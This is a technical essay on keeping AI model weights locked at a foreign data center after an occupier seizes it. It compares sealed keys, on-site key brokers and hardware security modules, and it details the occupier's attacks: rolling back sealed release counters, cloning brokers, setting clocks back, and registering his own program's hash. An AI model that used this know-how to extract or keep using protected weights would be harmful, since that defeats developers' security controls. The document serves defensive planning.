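
Cocoon uses an SGX sealing key to keep a TDX VM's disk readable across reboots on hardware that has no TDX sealing key. The VM makes a one-time key pair and gets a report from the processor that contains the VM's measurements and a hash of the public key. A program on the host passes the report to a small SGX enclave on the same machine.

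The enclave checks the report's authentication code, which only the processor that made the report can verify. This proves that the VM and the enclave share a processor, and it needs no network. The enclave then hashes four values together:

persistent key = SHA-256(SGX sealing key ‖ VM measurements ‖ TDX firmware level ‖ hash of the key's name)

The sign ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. The four values take 16, 48, 48 and 32 bytes, and the result is a 32-byte key. The enclave encrypts this key with the VM's public key and sends it back through the host, which can't read it. The VM gets the same key at every boot if nothing in the formula has changed.

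Before using the key, the VM has to check which enclave sent it. Otherwise the host could run a fake enclave and supply a key it chose. If the VM then encrypted the weight key with that key, the host could decrypt the weight key and use it to decrypt the weights. The check relies on Intel's certificates, so a site that restarts offline needs a stored copy of them.

Cocoon includes the whole firmware level in the hash. This is stricter than requesting an older version's key, because any TDX module update that changes the hash also changes the persistent key and makes the old files unreadable. Cocoon also warns that the key is permanently lost if the processor fails. It suggests that its worker machines might instead use a key known to the machine's owner. That approach is unsuitable for a weights developer, because the owner may be the host.

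### How fast a sealed site shrinks

After the cut-off, a server that nobody touches keeps running, as in every design. A restarted VM opens the sealed file and continues. A cold start restarts every server at once, and each recovers by itself. The occupier can't add a new server, because the new server's processor has a different secret and the developer never released a key to it. Moving an old disk into a replacement machine fails for the same reason.

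How long this lasts depends on which part breaks. The earlier estimates for servers that fetch their key abroad counted every interruption that might force a restart. With a sealed key, a restart does no harm, and only the loss of the processor destroys the key. In the older Meta training run, 2 of the 419 unexpected interruptions came from processors. Over 54 days and 2,048 servers, that is one processor failure per server every

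2,048 × 54 / 2 ≈ 55,300 days, or about 151 years.

Two failures are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate, and machines fail more often as they age. But even at four times the observed rate, 88 percent of the servers would have working processors after five years.

The GPUs fail much sooner. The same run had 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. If each interruption had destroyed a GPU, about 9 percent would fail in a year. After that year, an occupier with no spares would have all eight GPUs working in only 48 percent of the servers.

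He can do better by taking good GPUs out of broken servers. The sealing key doesn't depend on the GPUs, so a server with a working processor can still open its file after all eight of its GPUs are replaced. That would keep about 91 percent of the original capacity running after a year, compared with 25 percent of servers in the main estimate for keys fetched abroad. If he can also buy GPUs of an approved type, he loses even less capacity.

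A developer could make this harder by storing the identities of the eight original GPUs inside the sealed file and having the approved image reject any others. The occupier would then return to about 48 percent. But in normal times the host would have to contact the developer after every GPU swap, or about 7 times a year for every 10 servers at these rates.

Broadcom's *How to prepare a TPM enabled ESXi host for hardware changes* warns that on a server with a TPM, replacing the motherboard, processor, memory or even the small battery that preserves the firmware settings can wipe the security key, which somebody then has to restore by hand. If the administrators keep the recovery key on site, an occupier can use it too.

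### Ways a sealed site can grow

Sealing limits the weights to the original processors only if the approved image stops servers from passing decrypted weights to other machines. As noted earlier, restarted VMs might copy decrypted weights from servers still running. A full blackout ends that danger if keys are fetched at every boot, but not if they are sealed, because one original server can restart by itself and pass the weights to all the others, including machines that arrived after the seizure.

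Live migration can have the same effect. Intel specifies that sealing keys don't move with a VM. A VM that permits migration can't use sealing keys by default, but it can turn them on, and after a move it gets a different key that belongs to the new machine. The weight key is still in the VM's memory, so if the image is written to create a sealed file whenever it doesn't find one, it will seal the weight key to the new processor, and the occupier will have enrolled another server. The image should create a sealed file only as part of a fresh release from the developer.

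A host planning a seizure can also prepare while the links are still up. It could start the approved image once on each of 200 spare servers, let each one collect a sealed file, and then put the servers in storage. An automatic key service would treat every release as normal. The developer should therefore agree on the number of servers in advance and count the different processors that have received a key.

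### VMware's key persistence

Companies that encrypt ordinary virtual machines have had to make the same choice. VMware's vSphere, for example, is widely used software that runs VMs on a hypervisor called ESXi. In the standard setup, each ESXi server gets its encryption keys from a key server and keeps them in memory, so it has to fetch them again after a reboot. If the key server is down, it can't unlock its encrypted VMs.

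Key persistence removes that dependence. VMware's *Support for Key Persistence* explains that the server copies each key it receives to its TPM and restores it after a reboot. VMware intended this for small remote sites with poor connections, and says a TPM costs under $50. The server contacts the key server only if it finds no local copy, so a machine that already has a key can still use it after a reboot, even if the key has been disabled at the key server.

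VMware leaves key persistence off by default. The Defense Department's configuration guide for vSphere 8 requires administrators to disable it and delete all stored keys. STIG Viewer's *The ESXi host must disable key persistence* (2025) reproduces the guide's reasoning that key persistence protects availability "at the cost of confidentiality". The guide recommends that organizations weigh the risk of losing equipment against the need to keep it running, and rates a violation as medium severity.

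VMware gives similar advice. Tenable's *ESXi*, a compliance check based on that advice, recommends key persistence only where the servers' physical security is assured, because a thief who takes a server also gets the keys to its data. If the data center is seized, the developer can no longer count on the physical security of any server in it.

VMware also sells a setup that needs no outside key server. *vSphere Native Key Provider (NKP)* describes how each server in a cluster stores a copy of one master key, in its TPM if it has one. The servers can then restart on their own, but the management server and the backups also contain the master key. Administrators can load a backup at another site and run the encrypted VMs there. An occupier with such a backup wouldn't be limited to the old processors, so a developer who chooses sealing should check that no copy of the weight key exists on site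 in a more portable form.

The vSphere guidance is for a company whose own administrators run the hypervisor. They can turn on key persistence with two commands on the server. For model weights, that would let the host decide whether the key persists. Sealing the key inside a confidential VM is better in this respect because the developer makes that decision when writing the image.

### Offline mode for shielded VMs in Windows

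Microsoft's shielded VMs are closer to the case of model weights, since they are protected from the administrators of the server they run on. A separate Host Guardian Service checks the server's security state and releases the key that the VM needs to start. In a branch office with an unreliable connection, the VM can't start when the server can't reach that service.

Microsoft's *Branch office considerations*, which covers Windows Server 2019 and 2022, describes an offline mode in which the server keeps a copy of the VM's key, encrypted so that it works only in the server's current security configuration. If somebody turns off Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved boot software, or applies a new policy about which programs may run, the stored copy stops working, and the server has to pass attestation again before it can start the VM offline.

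Offline mode is off by default, and the guardian service's administrators turn it on, so whoever controls the keys decides whether to allow it. For a developer that distrusts the host, this is better than VMware's arrangement, but it still wouldn't stop an occupier. Microsoft describes no time limit for the stored key, only a requirement that the security configuration stay the same, and an occupier who wants to keep the VMs running has good reason not to change that configuration.

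## Running a key broker inside the facility

After the cut-off, a key broker inside the facility can still unlock a VM that restarts, just as a sealed key can. It can also unlock replacement servers and additional ones, as long as they are of an approved type. An occupier who seizes a site with a working broker can therefore keep the model running and add capacity. The occupier's main worry is that the broker will lose its own key. If the broker keeps the key only in memory, a blackout erases it, but a copy on a disk or in a special device may survive.

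### Setting up the broker

The broker gets the weight key from the developer once, and every model VM then gets it from the broker.

1. The developer builds a broker image. It contains the program that checks attestation, the reference values for approved software and hardware, and the rules for releasing the key.
2. The host starts this image in a confidential VM on an ordinary server. The broker does no AI computation, so it needs no GPUs.
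3. The broker attests to the developer's service abroad, as a model VM would in the overseas design, and receives the weight key.
4. A model VM starts and attests to the broker over the building's own network.
5. The broker checks the evidence against its stored reference values and releases the weight key if they match.

Only the third step needs a connection abroad. The last two happen again at every restart, whether or not the site is connected.

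While the links are up, the developer can send the broker new rules or order it to erase the key. After the links are cut, the broker keeps applying the last rules it received.

The broker's measurement has to cover its reference values and release rules as well as its program, unless the developer signs the values and rules separately. If the host could add to the list of approved images, it could approve its own program that prints the weight key.

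### The parts of Trustee

Trustee, an open-source package from the Confidential Containers project, acts as a broker. Red Hat, a software company that sells a version of it, describes three services. The key broker service receives requests and hands out keys, the attestation service checks evidence, and the reference value provider service stores the measurements that approved machines should produce. Inside the model VM, an attestation agent collects the evidence and a "confidential data hub" requests the key.

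The attestation service checks the evidence, and the key broker service then applies a second set of rules about which VMs may have which keys. By default, the broker refuses any client without valid evidence, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*.

These parts don't all have to be in one building. Red Hat describes a setup with two Trustee installations, where the first checks the evidence and issues a token, and the second releases the key to a VM that presents the token. If the developer kept the first one abroad and the occupier couldn't reuse an old token, every restart would need a new token from there, so after the cut-off the site would be no better off than with an overseas key service. Red Hat (2026) explains that Trustee can also keep its keys in HashiCorp Vault, a separate program for storing secrets, which it queries after each successful check. If Vault is abroad, the Trustee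 server in the building can't release anything by itself. Someone judging an existing site therefore has to find out where each part runs.

A Trustee server with all its parts on site may still need the internet. Red Hat's *Configure* explains that Trustee by default sends GPU evidence to an online service run by NVIDIA. A seized site with internet access could go on using that service unless NVIDIA refused, but a site without it couldn't unlock any GPU server. A host that expects long outages will want to remove this dependence. Red Hat supports fully offline checks for AMD's confidential VMs, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* tells operators of disconnected sites to store the GPU reference values in advance. (Some of the stored collateral expires, as discussed later.)

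The host must also be unable to change Trustee's settings. Red Hat's version keeps the reference values and release rules in ordinary configuration files that a cluster administrator can edit, and new reference values take effect without a restart. An occupier with that administrator's account could add the hash of his own program, start it in a confidential VM on approved hardware, and receive the weight key in readable form. One of the ready-made profiles, meant for testing, allows all requests.

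This is why Red Hat tells customers who run workloads on untrusted infrastructure that they "must deploy Red Hat build of Trustee in a trusted environment". For a model developer, the host's own cluster isn't one. The developer can run Trustee on its own premises as an overseas key service, or run it in an enclave at the facility and include its settings in the enclave's measurement.

### Replacement and added servers

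A broker's rules usually describe a type of machine, whereas a sealed key works on only one processor. Suppose an occupier seizes a site with 100 servers and later brings in 300 more of the same model. With sealed keys, the new servers can't run the model unless the approved software can pass them the weights. With a broker, all 300 can attest and receive the weight key, giving the site four times the capacity it had when the developer cut the links. The occupier only has to obtain approved hardware, which may be difficult if the developer's government restricts chip exports.

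The developer can remove this advantage by giving the broker a list of individual processors. AMD's signed report normally includes an identifier unique to the chip, so the broker can refuse any processor that isn't on the list. The developer signs each addition, and after the cut-off nobody can extend the list. The site then loses capacity as its processors fail, much like a site with sealed keys.

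Such a list would need little upkeep in normal operation. At the rate estimated earlier, one processor failure per server every 151 years, a site with 1,000 servers would need about seven additions a year, or more if technicians replaced whole servers instead of parts. Given how much the list would limit an occupier, it seems worth having in almost any local broker.

### One broker that keeps the key in memory

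The simplest broker keeps the weight key only in its enclave's encrypted memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this option because some VM-based enclaves have no persistent storage and cannot reproduce the same secret number after a restart. The enclave then has to run continuously, which they warn complicates the engineering.

Once this broker stops, the site is in the same position as one that has lost its overseas key service.

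Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems, has a key service like this called the Coordinator. The cluster stores the Coordinator's settings, so they survive a restart, but its keys are held only in memory. According to Edgeless Systems, a Coordinator that finds stored settings when it starts goes into recovery mode and waits for an operator to supply a secret seed. Any workload restarted in the meantime gets stuck while starting up. The recovery command in the company's guide takes the seed from the operator's working directory. A developer using Contrast would have to keep that directory out of the host country, since an occupier who found it on an administrator's laptop could recover the Coordinator himself.

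A broker's server should run longer than a GPU server, because GPUs cause many of the failures. In the older Meta training run, 220 of the 419 unexpected interruptions came from GPUs and their memory. The other 199 amount to one interruption per server every

2,048 × 54 / 199 ≈ 556 days.

At this rate, the broker has a 52 percent chance of running for a full year. While it runs, the occupier can restart any model server that fails. After it stops, the model servers drop out at the earlier rate of one interruption every 264 days. Averaged over all the dates on which the broker might stop, the share of servers still running after *t* days is

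(556 e^(−*t*/556) − 264 e^(−*t*/264)) / (556 − 264).

This gives 76 percent after a year, compared with 25 percent when the key comes from abroad. The formula assumes the occupier can repair or replace broken hardware, and leaves out power cuts.

The broker is easier to keep running through a power cut than the model servers are. A busy eight-GPU server can draw ten kilowatts or more, but the broker can run on a small machine that uses a few hundred watts. An occupier with one small generator could keep the broker running through a blackout that stops every GPU in the building, then use it to unlock all the servers when the power returns. A developer who counts on a blackout to end the occupier's use of the model should assume the occupier knows to keep the broker powered.

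A clear advantage of a memory-only broker for the developer is that it rarely needs the overseas service. It needs one key release each time it starts, perhaps once every year or two apart from updates and power cuts. By comparison, 10,000 servers that fetch their own keys need about 38 releases a day. With so few releases, a person could telephone the site before approving each one, however large the site is.

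### Several brokers that refill one another

A host will dislike having a whole site depend on one program's memory. The usual remedy is to run two or three brokers on different servers. When one restarts, it attests to another that is still running, which checks the restarted broker's measurement and sends it the weight key.

This nearly removes the risk of individual failures. If each broker stops once every 556 days, independently of the other, and takes a day to restart, two brokers will be down together about once every

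556² / 2 ≈ 155,000 days, or 423 years.

The occupier then only has to worry about events that stop all the brokers at once, such as a full power cut or a shared bug. He can reduce that risk too by starting another broker in a different building, because attestation doesn't show where a machine is. The developer can prevent this by allowing only listed processors to run the broker.

Running several copies of a key service doesn't by itself keep the key only in memory. Red Hat's guide shows how to run three copies of Trustee, but they all read the same stored settings and secrets. If those files survive a blackout in a form the software can open, the key survives too.

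### A sealed file or a hardware security module

A broker can also seal its weight key to its own processor, as a model VM does in the sealed design. After a blackout, it unseals the key and starts unlocking servers again. This is probably the best arrangement for an occupier, because the site can restart after a blackout, like a sealed site, and can add servers, like any site with a broker.

The weak point of this setup is the broker's processor. If it fails, the sealed file is useless, but an operator can run several brokers, each with its own sealed file. MarbleRun, another Edgeless Systems product, stores its state this way. According to Edgeless Systems' *Recovering the Coordinator*, a MarbleRun Coordinator that can't unseal its state needs a recovery secret and a matching private key, and running several instances makes such recoveries less common. Someone without them can still overwrite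 the old state and start afresh, but the new Coordinator won't have the old keys.

The sealed state should include the key, the reference values and the list of processors. Rollback is a danger here too, since an older copy may contain looser rules.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without letting them out. Companies have long used HSMs for banking and certificate keys. NVIDIA's open-source design for running models in containers doesn't include a key vault, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says the vault requires a hardware-backed product.

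An HSM would normally hold the wrapping key. The broker checks a model VM's attestation and then asks the HSM to unwrap the weight key. The wrapping key survives a power cut, but the broker has to log in to the HSM again afterwards, and someone may need to activate the HSM first. Many HSMs can require several people to present smart cards. If those people and their cards are abroad, a cold start fails after the cut-off. If the cards are in a safe at the facility, or the HSM activates automatically, the occupier can restart the site.

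The broker's HSM credential also needs as much protection as the wrapping key, because an HSM typically unwraps a key for any program that presents the right credential. If the broker runs outside an enclave, an occupier who copies its credential can have the HSM unwrap the weight key and then read the weights, even though the wrapping key never leaves the HSM.

| Event after the cut-off | One memory-only broker | Several memory-only brokers | Sealed file | HSM |
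|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model server keeps running | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| One model VM restarts | Gets the key | Gets the key | Gets the key | Gets the key |
| A server is replaced | Gets the key if approved | Gets the key if approved | Gets the key if approved | Gets the key if approved |
| A new server is added | Gets the key if approved | Gets the key if approved | Gets the key if approved | Gets the key if approved |
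| A broker restarts | No more keys | Another broker refills it | Opens its file | Works if it can log in to the HSM |
| Cold start, including the broker | No key | No key | Gets the key | Depends on who can activate the HSM and log in |

The middle rows apply when the broker is running. "If approved" means the new machine is of an accepted type and its processor is on the developer's list of approved processors, if there is one.

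### Microsoft's branch-office server

Microsoft's shielded VMs, which get their keys from a Host Guardian Service, had the same problem in branch offices with poor connections. Before it added an offline mode, Microsoft recommended running a second guardian server in the branch. Someone there might steal the server's keys, so Microsoft also advised putting the server in a shielded VM.

That VM also needs a guardian to release its key before it can start, and Microsoft's design uses the main data center as that guardian. The local server can then start the branch's other shielded VMs without using the outside link. If the branch loses power while it is cut off, the local server can't start, and the other VMs stay locked as well.

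For model weights, this is a useful variation on the memory-only broker. The broker can keep its settings and keys on an encrypted disk, as long as only the developer's service abroad can unlock that disk. After an ordinary blackout the broker makes one request abroad and then unlocks the rest of the site. After a seizure, the occupier can use the broker only until it next stops. (Turning on the later offline mode for the guardian's own VM could undo this, because the server would then have a stored key to start it with.)

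Microsoft also told companies to register each server with both guardian services and to use different certificates in every branch. Registration gives much the same control as a list of processors. Separate certificates limit the damage from a compromised branch, but they would help a model developer less, because every site may have the same weights and a thief would need to break into only one.

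### Who controls NVIDIA's on-premises key system

In its 2026 reference design, NVIDIA has the developer load the model keys and the policy for releasing them into a key management system on the customer's premises. NVIDIA states in its conclusion that the developer controls the keys, but the rest of the documentation divides that control between the developer, who sets the rules for releasing the keys, and the customer, who controls the infrastructure and decides how to keep the system available.

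The example product comes from the security company Fortanix, which offers it both as an online service and as software for the customer's own site. With the online service, a seized site would still depend on someone outside the building. NVIDIA says customers choose the setup with Fortanix and their own security team, and doesn't mention the developer at that point. Since this choice largely determines whether a seized site can restart, the developer should insist on a say in it.

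The division of control is workable while the links are up, because the developer can change the rules or disable a key. Once the links are cut, the developer can do neither and must rely on the rules it loaded earlier, while the occupier has the machines, the backups and the administrators.

The administrators who approve key releases may matter most. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't protect against. If that administrator works at the site, an occupier can use threats to get the occupier's software image approved, and then obtain readable weights.

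NVIDIA's container version has a related problem. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* has the developer run the verifier, the reference-value service and the key-release service, or hire someone to run them. But in the step-by-step flow for the same version, the software supplier and the platform operator, which is the host, register the reference values. Unless the developer has to sign each new value, an occupier could use the host's access to register a value for his own program.

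Emergency repairs need the same safeguard. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator relaunch or replace a confidential VM to restore service. If the relaunch or replacement changes anything the measurement covers, the system stops releasing keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. The developer should make sure only its own staff outside the host country can give that approval.

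The container version also lets the operator choose where the broker runs. In NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template*, each site records whether Trustee runs in the same cluster as the model or outside it, and which key store it uses. The operator decides whether to run several copies of Trustee and whether to use an external key store. Depending on these choices, a site that follows NVIDIA's design may restart easily after a seizure or not at all.

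Red Hat advises keeping Trustee in a trusted environment, but one of its product managers has also presented an architecture for hosting models on other people's premises (Entenza, 2026). In this architecture, a key broker releases the weights' decryption keys only to verified enclaves. This is meant to keep administrators with full access to the hardware from reading the weights, which a broker can do even while an occupier runs the model.

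### RAND's rule against theft

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options for the key service: the cloud company's own service, a separate one on a machine the developer owns, or one inside the enclave that runs the model. The second option covers any machine the developer owns, so it would include a developer's server at the host's site. An occupier would seize that server along with everything else.

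They argue that a report for RAND, an American research institute, effectively requires a local key broker for the most dangerous models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to prevent theft by attackers ranging from leading hacking groups to the most capable states.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, the report strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, where it is available. It calls for a key that is "confidentially generated and stored within the TEE", another term for an enclave. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, has inside knowledge of the report, since it says its chief executive was a co-author. But the third placement is still an interpretation of that requirement.

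The requirement, as they summarize it, mentions enclaves but not buildings or countries, so a developer could run its overseas key service in an enclave too. The wrapping key would then stay in protected hardware abroad, and the weight key would travel encrypted from that enclave to the model's. Whether this meets the requirement depends on whether "the TEE" means any enclave or only the one running the model.

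Under a strict reading, the rule would exclude even an ordinary local broker, because the developer generates the weight key at home and sends it over. To comply, an enclave at the site would have to generate the key, receive the weights over an encrypted connection and encrypt them for storage. If that enclave kept the key only in memory, the developer would have to resend the weights, about a terabyte, after every full blackout, instead of a 32-byte key.

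A rule against theft favors keeping the key in an enclave, because that leaves fewer places to steal it from. An attacker who hacks an ordinary key service, or bribes one of its administrators, may be able to copy the wrapping key and decrypt a stolen weight file anywhere. If the key exists only inside an enclave, administrators have no copy to hand over. But if that enclave is in the seized building, the developer can't withhold the key, and the occupier doesn't need to steal it because the approved software will use it for him.

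A developer might reasonably accept this tradeoff for a model whose leak would be catastrophic. The tradeoff is worse if whoever seizes the machine can extract the key from the hardware, and they would have months to try. A key service in an enclave on the developer's own premises abroad avoids most of this conflict. Its administrators can't copy the wrapping key, and the developer can still refuse to release the weight key to a seized site.

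## Making a local key stop working after the links are cut

A developer that leaves a key on site can still try to limit it, for example with an expiry date, a maximum number of releases or a remote delete order. After a seizure, however, the occupier controls the server clock that supplies the date, the disks that store the release count and the network that has to carry the delete order. The most reliable limits either keep their records in hardware the occupier can't reset or require part of the key from abroad. But the second option makes the site depend on a foreign connection again, which the local key was meant to avoid.

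### Orders to delete the key

The developer can send the site a signed order to erase the key, but the order has to arrive before the links are cut, and the host's network can drop it even before then. The developer should therefore have the enclave return a signed receipt that contains a fresh nonce, and should assume the deletion failed if no receipt comes back.

Deleting the key is most useful in a slow takeover that the developer notices early. If a local broker keeps the key only in memory and erases it, and the model VMs also erase their copies and stop, nothing is left at the site to unlock the weights.

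A sealed key is harder to delete because the host can copy the file that holds it. Suppose the host backs up a server on Monday, and on Tuesday the VM receives a delete order and erases its sealed file. On Wednesday the occupier restores Monday's backup and starts the same image on the same processor, and the VM unseals the weight key again. Restoring the backup also removes any record of the deletion that the VM left on the disk.

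The developer can avoid this by keeping part of the secret in a device with its own memory, such as a TPM or an HSM. Backups of the server's disks don't include that part, so they can't restore it after it is erased from the device. Many HSMs can export their own encrypted backups, though, and the developer has to know where those are.

### A broker that may release the key 100 times

A quota seems to need neither a network nor a clock. The developer tells the broker to release the weight key at most 100 times and raises the limit regularly while the links are up. After the links are cut, nobody raises the limit, so the broker stops releasing the key once it reaches it.

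At the main failure rate used earlier, a server restarts about once every 264 days. A site with *N* servers and *q* releases left can therefore cover ordinary restarts for about

264 × *q* / *N* days.

A quota of 100 releases, enough to restart all 100 servers once, would last the occupier about 264 days if the power stayed on. Restarting the site after a single blackout would use all 100 releases at once, and each server the occupier adds uses one. The developer could set a smaller quota, but then an honest host that lost its power and its foreign link together couldn't restart the whole site.

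The broker has to keep a count of the releases it has made. Suppose it seals the count in a file on the host's disk, and the occupier copies the file when the count is zero. After 100 releases, the broker stops releasing the key. The occupier shuts it down, puts the old file back and starts it again. The broker reads a count of zero and releases the key another 100 times.

This is a rollback attack. The seal on the old file is genuine, and the file is unchanged since the broker wrote it. *CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on restarting crashed enclaves safely, explains that sealing protects a file's integrity but doesn't show that the file is the latest version.

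The occupier could also clone the broker. If he starts ten copies from the same file, each reads a count of zero and allows 100 releases, for a total of 1,000. Even if the file works on only one processor, the server with that processor can run all ten copies as small VMs.

A defense against rollback doesn't necessarily stop cloning. Liu and colleagues leave cloning out of their analysis and suggest using a TPM against it. The first copy of the broker could, for example, change a TPM register that only a reboot of the server resets, and any later copy would refuse to run if it found the register changed. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025), which covers moving enclave programs between machines, ties each running program to a single identifier and rejects a second copy with the same identifier. A broker that borrowed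 this idea would still need to keep its list of identifiers somewhere the occupier can't roll back.

### Counters that only go up

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that software can raise but never lower. Usually, each time the broker changes its records, it raises the counter and then seals the records together with the new value. When it restarts, it compares the value in the sealed file with the value in the hardware. If the file is from before the first release, its value is 0 while the hardware counter is at 100, so the broker refuses to continue.

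Liu and colleagues report that a TPM takes about 97 milliseconds to raise a counter and 35 to read one. They consider this too slow for their database, which records a constant stream of transactions. The delay hardly matters for a key broker, because even a cold start of 1,000 servers would add only about 97 seconds of counter updates.

Crashes cause more trouble because the broker can't raise the counter and save the file in a single step. If it raises the counter first and the power fails before it saves, the newest file is one count behind the hardware and the broker locks itself out. If it saves first and crashes before raising the counter, it will still accept the older file. An occupier can cut the power at any time, so the developer should have the broker raise the counter first. While the links are up, the developer can repair an accidental lockout by sending the key again.

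A simple quota can avoid the problem by counting releases with the hardware counter. Suppose the counter stands at 5,000 when the developer sends the key. The sealed file then contains the key and an instruction to stop at 5,100, and the broker raises the counter by one before every release. Restoring an old copy of this file doesn't help the occupier, since the copy has the same limit or a lower one. Cloning the broker doesn't help either if all the clones have to use the same counter. If the broker crashes after raising the counter but before releasing the key, one release is lost.

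AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs have no lasting counter of their own, so the broker has to use one elsewhere in the building. If it uses a TPM, it must check that it is connected to the chip the developer enrolled, and that the host can't alter the messages between them. Otherwise the occupier could attach a different TPM, or write a program that always returns "5,000". Wilde and colleagues point to another option, a small replay-protected area in the flash chips common in phones and cars. Their method of keeping an enclave's records current slowed programs by less than 1.5 percent, but they built it for RISC-V processors in vehicles and small devices.

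When the releases run out, VMs that already have the key keep running, and the site loses running VMs at the same rate as a site that fetched its keys from abroad.

### Keeping the count on several machines

Several brokers can keep the count for one another. If one restarts from an old file, the others correct it using the count they still have in memory.

Liu and colleagues compare this approach with hardware counters and combine the two in a system called CHIMERA. A restarted machine uses a trusted counter to check the small records that only it keeps, such as its vote for the group's leader, and rebuilds the long shared transaction log from the other machines. They added CHIMERA to Braft and ZooKeeper, two widely used coordination programs, running in Intel TDX VMs on a public cloud. CHIMERA processed more transactions and recovered faster than the earlier methods they tested.

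Those gains matter little to a broker that handles four releases a day, but the paper's assumption about the attacker does matter. The paper assumes that he controls at most *f* of the system's 2*f* + 1 machines at any time. With five machines, he may control the operating systems of two, feed them old files and restart them at will. The other three behave correctly and outvote them.

An occupier who seizes a building with five brokers in it can switch them all off together and restore an old file on each, so that no machine has the correct count. CHIMERA's proof of correctness doesn't cover this case. Adding more brokers in the same building doesn't help, because the occupier controls those too.

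The assumption can hold if the brokers are in different countries. Suppose two are at the site and three are abroad, and at least three of the five must record every release. Once the links are cut, the two local brokers can't release the key because they are one short of the required three. If the developer instead puts three at the site and two abroad, perhaps to keep the service running when the foreign link fails, the occupier has enough brokers to release the key.

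### Expiry dates and the occupier's clock

Suppose a sealed file bars use of the key after March 1, and the occupier seizes the site on February 1. A VM ordinarily gets the date from the host when it starts, so on March 1 he sets the host's clock back to February 1 and restarts the VM. It decrypts the key and runs for another 28 days. He can keep using the key past its expiry date by repeating this once a month.

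An enclave can often measure how long it has been running, but it can't work out the date by itself. In a TDX VM, Intel's hardware and firmware supply a cycle counter that the host can't slow down or set back. Newer AMD processors offer similar protection as an option called Secure TSC, and the approved image should refuse to run without it. An SGX program has no comparable protection. The TDX and AMD counters start over with each new VM, so they don't show how long the server was off or how long an earlier VM ran.

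A TPM's clock continues from its saved value after a restart, and software can't ordinarily set it back. But it stops when the TPM has no power, and a sudden power cut can lose the time since the last save, up to about an hour. The clock therefore tracks running time fairly well but can't reliably tell the date.

Wilde and colleagues say that no commercial enclave design provides features such as secure timekeeping throughout a program's life. They want a trusted timer for car features that drivers pay for by the hour, where the car's owner has a reason to underreport use. Their timer too measures how long an enclave has run, and it adds only about 50 lines of code to the chip's most privileged software.

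Running time is probably the better thing to limit. The developer can combine a protected timer with a monotonic counter to grant the site a fixed number of hours in advance. The VM raises the counter by one before each hour of operation and stops when the counter has gone up by 672, the limit set in the sealed file. This gives the server 28 days of use, however often the occupier restarts it or changes the date. Turning it off saves the remaining hours for later but doesn't add any. At 97 milliseconds each, all 672 updates take about 65 seconds.

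In a sealed design, every server needs such a counter. A local broker needs only one for the site, but the model VMs must then renew their permission with the broker and stop when they can't, or they would keep running after the broker's time had run out.

The VM could also get the date from a time service abroad. It would send a nonce, and the service would sign it together with the current time. The occupier could block the response but couldn't forge it or reuse an old one. If the VM won't decrypt the key without a recent response, the occupier can't get around the expiry date. The time service never has the key and needn't belong to the developer, so the host may find it easier to accept than an overseas key service. But every restart would again need a working connection to the outside.

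### Certificates that expire

A local broker may eventually stop working even if nobody planned it. It checks attestation using the manufacturer's certificates and revocation lists, known as collateral, and some of these files expire.

Intel's signed files on which firmware versions are up to date and its lists of revoked processor certificates have the shortest validity periods, typically 30 days. AMD's certificates for individual chips last about seven years and its root certificates about 25, so their expiry puts no useful limit on how long a seized site can keep using its key. For NVIDIA's GPUs, the main obstacle to working offline is usually the online revocation check, which the operator has to replace with stored answers or switch off. The manufacturers can change all these periods, so someone assessing a real site should check the dates in its stored files.

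An expired file has an effect only if the broker's policy rejects it. Intel's verification library reports expired collateral separately from its verdict on the signature and the software, and leaves the response to the calling program. Some operators will accept expired files for a grace period, since rejecting them would lock their own site during a long outage. The calling program also supplies the date the library checks against. If it takes that date from the host, the occupier can keep last month's files valid by setting the host's clock back.

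Even a strict broker with a good clock might not stop the occupier. Collateral is public, and the manufacturer signs it, so it doesn't matter how it reaches the site. He can download new files elsewhere and carry them in on a USB stick without the developer's help.

Expiry becomes more useful if the manufacturer revokes the certificates of the seized processors. The occupier would then want to keep using the old lists, which don't include the revocation. A broker that enforces expiry with a trustworthy clock would reject those lists within about a month on Intel hardware, and with the new lists it would refuse the seized processors. The developer can't arrange this alone, because the chipmaker, and perhaps its government, decides whether to revoke the certificates.

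Expired collateral can stop a server with a sealed key only if the approved image checks the GPUs' certificates at each start.

### Limits that exist only in memory

Rollback works because the broker reads its records from a disk. A broker that keeps both the key and its limits in memory has no file for the occupier to restore. It loses the key in a cold start, but an occupier with a generator can keep it running for a year or more.

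A timer closes much of that gap. The broker could erase its key 14 days after the last signed message from the developer, measuring the time with the protected cycle counter. The occupier can't set the counter back. If he restarts the broker to reset the timer, he loses the key. The model VMs need the same rule for their own copies of the key and the weights, or they will keep running without the broker.

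This is simpler than a sealed file with a hardware counter, and it doesn't rely on a TPM. An honest host is worse off in one situation. If a blackout stops the broker while the foreign link is down, the site stays offline until the link returns. A host that can keep one small machine on a battery may accept that risk.

A broker that sends the key to another broker also has to pass on the time remaining. If the recipient started with a fresh 14 days, two brokers could keep each other going forever by restarting in turn. The two brokers also have to divide any quota of releases. A broker with 60 releases left might give 30 to the new one and keep 30. If both had 60, the occupier could multiply the quota by starting more brokers.

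### Splitting the key between countries

The developer can also arrange things so that the site never stores enough to recover the weight key by itself. In the simplest version, the developer generates a random number *A* as long as the weight key *K* and computes a second number *B* such that

*K* = *A* XOR *B*.

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If *A* is 0110 and *B* is 1101, then *K* is 1011. Someone who has only *A* learns nothing about *K*, because for every possible *K* there is a *B* that would produce it.

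A local broker stores one share of the key, *A*, and a service abroad stores the other, *B*. When a model VM starts, it attests to both, receives their shares and combines them in its encrypted memory. A VM that starts after the links are cut gets *A* but not *B*, so the weights stay locked. Rolling back the broker or changing its clock does not unlock them, because *B* was never on its disk.

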